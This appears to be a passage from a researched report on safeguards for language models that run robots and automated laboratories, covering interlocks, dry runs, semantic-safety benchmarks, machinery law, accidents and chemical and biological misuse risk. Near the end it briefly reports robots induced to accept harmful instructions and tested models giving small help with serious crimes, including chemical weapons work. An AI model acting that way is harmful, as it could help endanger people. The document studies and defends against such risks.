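A hard limit is the simplest protection, because the driver can reject a dangerous value without any information about the command's purpose. QuEra reports that MHS enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the connection to the hardware, independently of the model. An interlock prevents dangerous combinations, like the switch that turns off a microwave oven when the door opens. Laboratories need interlocks because two commands can each be within their limits and still be dangerous together. For example, an arm may be allowed to enter an instrument, and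 the instrument may be allowed to close its lid, but not at the same time.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon tested protections of this kind on equipment connected to three computers. They created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved.

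This is encouraging, but a system that blocked only 61% of such faults would still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests. The faults were also present before the work began. Tests in which a plate slips or a tube leaks mid-movement would be harder, because the system would have to detect the change and determine whether it was safe to stop.

In a dry run, software tries out commands before the real machine receives them. QLab, a research group at the University of Maryland, uses dry runs with a language-model agent that controls an experiment on trapped ions. Each command needs a digital token matching its exact contents before it can reach the hardware. A person issues tokens for the most sensitive actions. For others, a simulation runs the agent's script and checks each operation against preset limits. Because each token matches only one command, the agent can't get approval for one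 action and then carry out another.

The agent still did useful work under these restrictions. It found a way to cancel magnetic interference from the mains supply, which increased the time the ion kept its quantum state from 0.18 to about 1.5 milliseconds. But a simulation can catch only the problems it includes. A simulation that assumes liquids have no bubbles would have approved Genentech's second attempt in the same well.

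An emergency stop has to work even if the model or the network fails. Language models are also too slow to control one. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Even at 25 centimetres a second, a traditional speed limit for working close to an industrial robot, an arm would travel between about 60 centimetres and 1.25 metres while the model produced one command.

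Cutting the power isn't always safe. A two-legged robot may fall on someone, and a chemical mixture may overheat if its stirrer stops. Designers therefore have to work out a safe stopping procedure for each machine, which sometimes means keeping part of it running.

Human sign-off is the most flexible safeguard but the hardest to scale. If a person spent 30 seconds checking each of 36,000 operations, the checks would take 300 hours. People doing such repetitive work would probably start approving commands without reading them. It is more practical for a person to approve the whole script first, and then be asked again only when a command is unusually dangerous or a reading differs from the script's expected value.

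Another option is to let a language model supervise a robot policy. Berman and colleagues tested this with a VLA that proposed movements and a language model that could accept or replace them. Supervision lowered performance on tasks the VLA could already do. Earlier language models removed most of the VLA's ability, while the best recent ones preserved most of it and also helped with tasks the VLA couldn't do alone. A supervising model can be useful, but it can also add its own mistakes, so people have to test the two models together.

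### Can a robot recognise a dangerous request?

A fixed speed limit won't stop a robot from putting a soft toy on a hot stove. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models recognise this kind of danger. Each question describes or shows a scene and asks about an action, such as whether a robot chef should leave the kitchen with the stove on. Others ask about using a vegetable slicer without its guard or leaving a wet school floor without a warning sign.

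The Google DeepMind researchers based some questions on hospital injury reports. For others, they took ordinary photographs from robots, had an AI model add something dangerous such as a chainsaw, and generated good and bad instructions for the new scene. The test set contains 2,273 instructions, and people labelled some of them as a standard for comparison.

Sermanet and colleagues also tried giving the models a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. They generated rules from the dangerous scenes and had a model revise the rules when they led to poor answers. For one set of rules, revision raised agreement with people's judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result was 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or no rules.

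That still leaves disagreement on about one answer in six. Suppose a robot receives 1,000 instructions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a checker judges both kinds correctly 84.3% of the time. The checker would let through one or two dangerous instructions and block about 155 harmless ones. A real checker could do much better, because most everyday requests are easier than the benchmark's questions and newer models have probably improved. Some of the disagreements may also be about taste rather than danger.

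Answering a question about a scene is easier than acting safely in it. A robot may correctly answer that it shouldn't bump into a child and still miscalculate where the child is. Sermanet and colleagues showed that a robot could reject actions that broke its constitution, but their 84.3% figure measures how well actions were judged, not how many accidents were avoided. Such tests can help designers choose which model plans a robot's work, but a separate system should still limit the robot's speed and force.

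### Machine-safety standards and European law

Factories had safety standards for robots long before language models existed. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13849 covers the parts of a control system that keep a machine safe. Engineers list the faults that could occur, design the system to cope with them, and test whether it does. ISO (2026) has drafted a new edition of the part of ISO 13849 about testing, which adds material on transmission errors and "soft errors", such as a bit in memory that changes by accident.

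ISO 13849 grades a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. Performance level d, which is common for robots, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. A model that sends one command a minute and gets 99.9% right makes an error about every 17 hours. Most of those errors wouldn't be dangerous, but the gap is why engineers want a simple, separate circuit to stop the robot arm when someone comes too close.

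The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists the corrected date. Machinery placed on the market before the change must comply with the old directive, according to Baker McKenzie (2025), so many older robots will remain in use.

The regulation covers safety functions based on machine learning for the first time. For certain high-risk products, the maker can no longer just declare that the machine complies, and an outside body has to assess it. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* argues that an MHS file that restricts an arm's speed and angles may become a regulated safety component. That seems possible, but a fixed speed limit doesn't learn, so it wouldn't necessarily fall under the stricter rules for AI. Those rules also don't automatically apply to a language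 model that only chooses where the arm should go while a separate system keeps people safe.

In 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed part of this framework. The EU's AI Act would have placed its own technical requirements on AI in machinery, alongside those of the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery into a part of the Act where the Act's technical requirements don't apply directly, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The Northern Ireland Assembly, which considered the change because the Machinery Regulation applies there too, notes that the Omnibus also amends the regulation to integrate the Act's requirements better. The regulation's start date in January stayed the same.

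Makers wanted fewer overlapping rules, and industry groups had asked for the AI assessments under the Machinery Regulation to begin at least 24 months later (*Joint industry position*). Critics worry about workers' safety. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that AI increasingly does the job of mechanical safeguards, so its failure could seriously injure or kill someone. How much protection is lost depends on what the Machinery Regulation and its future standards require instead. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the latest science until harmonised standards are available.

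The regulation may not cover some early users of these systems, because it excludes machinery built specially for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. This could include parts of a self-driving laboratory. But a factory that adds a language model to an existing robot may take on a manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard.

### Injuries and damage so far

Automated machines have injured and killed people, but the well-documented cases mostly involve conventional robots and cars rather than language models. Larry Layne, an occupational safety researcher, counted 41 robot-related deaths at US workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many victims were doing maintenance when a robot struck them. Barriers and emergency stops had made normal operation safer, but people still had to go inside the barriers to repair the machines.

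The Cruise accident of October 2023 shows how a supposedly safe response can be dangerous when software misreads a situation. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then misidentified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres underneath the car. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes the injury as severe and also faults the company's handling of the dragging.

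A human supervisor may not prevent an accident either. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. American investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The supervisor behind the wheel had been looking at a phone for much of the journey and reacted too late.

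The published accounts of the MHS trials describe spoiled samples, failed recoveries and lost time, but no injuries. However, these trials were closely supervised, and the companies involved chose what to publish. Laboratories don't have to publish every broken instrument or near miss, whereas American rules require driverless car companies to report many crashes to the government. The lack of known injuries therefore doesn't show that language models can safely run machines unattended.

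## Could these systems help someone do deliberate harm?

Unlike the accidents and failed experiments described so far, deliberate harm can come from a machine that works exactly as intended. Chemistry and biology cause the most concern because much of their knowledge and equipment is dual use, meaning it can serve both useful and harmful ends. For example, findings about a virus may help someone design either a vaccine or a weapon.

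The argument that AI increases this danger has four steps:

1. Someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon needs knowledge, materials, hands-on skill and time.
2. Language models make the knowledge easier to find and apply.
3. Automated laboratories might reduce the need for hands-on skill and save time.
4. More people could therefore complete such a project, or complete it sooner.

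How much AI adds depends on the barriers that remain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has a 50% chance of getting the knowledge, 20% of getting the materials, 10% of mastering the practical work and 50% of finishing before giving up. If all four are necessary and independent, the chance of success is 0.5%. An adviser that raised the first figure to 100% would only double the total, to 1%. A laboratory that also raised the third figure to 50% would bring it to 5%. But if nobody could get the materials, the chance would be zero whatever AI did about the rest.

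### Designs on a computer

The best-known early warning came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs. To prepare a conference talk about misuse, its researchers tested whether their molecule generator could propose toxic molecules instead of medicines. It produced deadly designs in under six hours, according to Tech Brew (2022). *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports the result, which King's College London (2022) describes as a thought experiment that became a computational proof.

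The experiment took place entirely on a computer, so it is evidence only about knowledge. A predicted poison may turn out to be harmless or impossible to make. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) considers the fear unreasonable and says the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. This is a good objection to the idea that a lack of new designs holds attackers back. It is less convincing if a new design could get past controls written for known substances.

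AI designs have since worked outside the computer. In August 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 functional viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the work could lead to new treatments. Trained scientists did the work, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do.

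### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus, without handling a dangerous one. They received goals and safety training but no procedures. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual misuse filters switched off. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

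The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). On the easiest task, growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, though a gap of that size could be chance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

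So few people finished that the main comparison is inconclusive. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of success. They therefore combined the data from all the tasks after the trial, and estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners would succeed at such a task without a model, an estimated 28% would succeed with one, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The data are compatible with some harm to performance, no effect, or a substantial benefit.

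Lack of manual skill partly explains the low success rates. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows what the hands should do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later studied the participants' conversations and found that the models had also often given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models may give fewer wrong answers, so the result may not hold for long, even if those models can't give a beginner manual skill.

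The trial was also easier than reality in some ways. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into one project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and no machines to do the work for them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case or applying it to models connected to automated laboratories. Two organisations with an interest in the subject helped fund the trial: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They advised on the design but had no authority over it.

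### What developers conclude about newer models

AI developers set thresholds for how much a model could help someone make such weapons, and add protections when a model may have reached one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make them, so it added stronger protections as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give such help.

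Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, so the two kinds of evidence overlap. They don't contradict each other, because the developer hadn't found a danger but couldn't rule one out, and the trial could have missed a real effect.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company's tests had clearly placed the 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance for today's models. It therefore restricts a wide range of dual-use questions on recent models such as Claude Fable 5. The trial didn't study sophisticated users, who already have much of the practical skill that the novices lacked.

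Anthropic also described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Some of this work could have made a virus more dangerous, and some involved toxins that might also lead to medicines. The researchers were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked the stronger models, and the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help with planning and data. In another, a much newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

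These cases are rare public evidence of what people do with such models, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic withheld names and technical details. They suggest that AI now saves trained researchers time, which is a different danger from turning a beginner into an expert. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic concluded the cases weren't evidence of imminent biological threats. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

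Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 security specialists, 70% of whom believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Informed opinion can be wrong, as it was when the forecasters consulted before Hong and colleagues' trial overestimated how well both groups would do.

### Could an automated laboratory replace the missing skill?

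No published trial seems to have given beginners an automated laboratory and measured what they could do with it. The evidence for this step comes from projects with harmless aims, such as AutoDNA and the GPT-5 experiments at Ginkgo. In both, experts had built and prepared the laboratory.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, argues that a person can now request an experiment that depends on this expertise without having it themselves. He therefore wants laboratories run by AI agents to check proposed experiments for misuse, control who has access, and record who authorised the work. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, doubts that AutoDNA has enough human oversight. Haibo Chen, one of its developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated security plan, with steps that require human approval and a way to pause an experiment. His answer supports the view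 that governance lags behind the technology, since the laboratory could run experiments for a week before such a plan was in place.

Others emphasise how much still depends on people. Turner himself points out that AutoDNA's demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals, and that people had to handle a few equipment failures. He adds that the research doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials for one, creating a dangerous biological agent in unsupervised experiments or releasing a pathogen.

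For a beginner working alone today, the second position seems right. Few people can use an automated laboratory, and its staff may notice what a customer sends them. But this is a weak basis for predicting the next ten years, because the purpose of laboratory automation is to remove the need for manual skill. It is also only modestly reassuring that no case is known, because such laboratories are new and few, and anyone running a weapons project would try to keep it secret.

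### Why safety limits don't detect a harmful purpose

In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou writes that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." For example, AutoDNA's dry run of its code can catch an attempt to measure a sample that isn't there, but it can't determine why someone wants the measurement.

The limits in a device's driver may also fail to stop a harmful experiment, because it may need only ordinary temperatures and volumes. They could even help someone with bad intentions by preventing mistakes that would ruin the experiment. To judge the purpose, a reviewer needs information that the command doesn't contain, such as what the sample is, who asked for the work and how they plan to use the result. The reviewer also has to consider the whole project, because each step may look normal on its own.

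Robots have a similar problem, as researchers have induced robots driven by language models to accept harmful instructions.

### Checking orders for DNA

Materials are the barrier that AI affects least directly and that governments have done most to protect. Many biological projects need custom-made DNA, which laboratories usually buy from specialised companies. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a careful supplier compares each order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If the supplier finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

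In the United States this checking has been largely voluntary. It costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from one that doesn't. Someone who wants to do harm could then order from the least careful supplier. Gammack works in the industry and would benefit from rules that bind his competitors, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy on DNA screening. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen orders with software that a government institute has verified, confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop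 machines that make DNA in a laboratory, which must refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't apply to buyers without federal funding. A supplier that serves only private customers can therefore choose not to screen. A later administration could also change the policy without a vote in Congress.

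A law could close the gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The House has its own bill, and neither had passed by mid-November. Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, as did leaders of companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). California is considering its own rules, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses similar efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules could spread screening to other countries, because foreign suppliers want access to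 the American market.

Compulsory screening would still need regular updates, because a database of known threats will always have trouble with unfamiliar ones. In October 2025, researchers reported that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the screening software in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times. They didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Encouragingly, they reported the gap privately first, and the software companies issued fixes before the study appeared.

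*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Up to one supplier in five might still not screen, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it unclear which ones those are. It also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

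### Checking experiments, users and records

A laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers needs its own checks. If it orders DNA for a customer, the supplier may know only the laboratory, so the laboratory is in the best position to find out who the customer is and what the experiment is for. The November policy regulates purchases of DNA and of the machines that make it, but doesn't set up a review of every experiment a customer submits.

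The closest American rule on experiments dates from July 2026. It restricts dangerous research that gives a pathogen new properties, as well as certain international research (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The policy replaces rules based on a list of pathogens with an assessment of what the research could lead to. The director of the National Institutes of Health says it will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such research (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

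This approach could cover a new organism that isn't on any list, but it is harder to automate. A program can check a name against a list much more easily than it can predict the consequences of an experiment. A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments would probably need software to pick out the doubtful ones and specialists to review them. Turner recommends testing the complete system to see whether it catches prohibited experiments before they run.

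Language models can also refuse to help, but they don't do so reliably. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that, in certain tests where two of its models operated a computer, they had sometimes given small amounts of help with serious crimes, including efforts to develop chemical weapons (Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026)). Refusals by one company's models don't prevent someone from using another's.

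A stricter filter would block useful research too. In Anthropic's two cases about toxins, the filter let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted. Vetting would help hospitals and universities with a good reputation, but small laboratories and those in poorer countries might struggle to qualify.

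Vetting also works better with records. Investigators can use a log to connect requests that looked harmless individually and find out who approved them, although the log doesn't stop an experiment. Anthropic considers some retention of users' data necessary for detecting misuse. Drug companies may object because the records could reveal an unpublished medicine, so laboratories will have to decide who can read them and how long to keep them.
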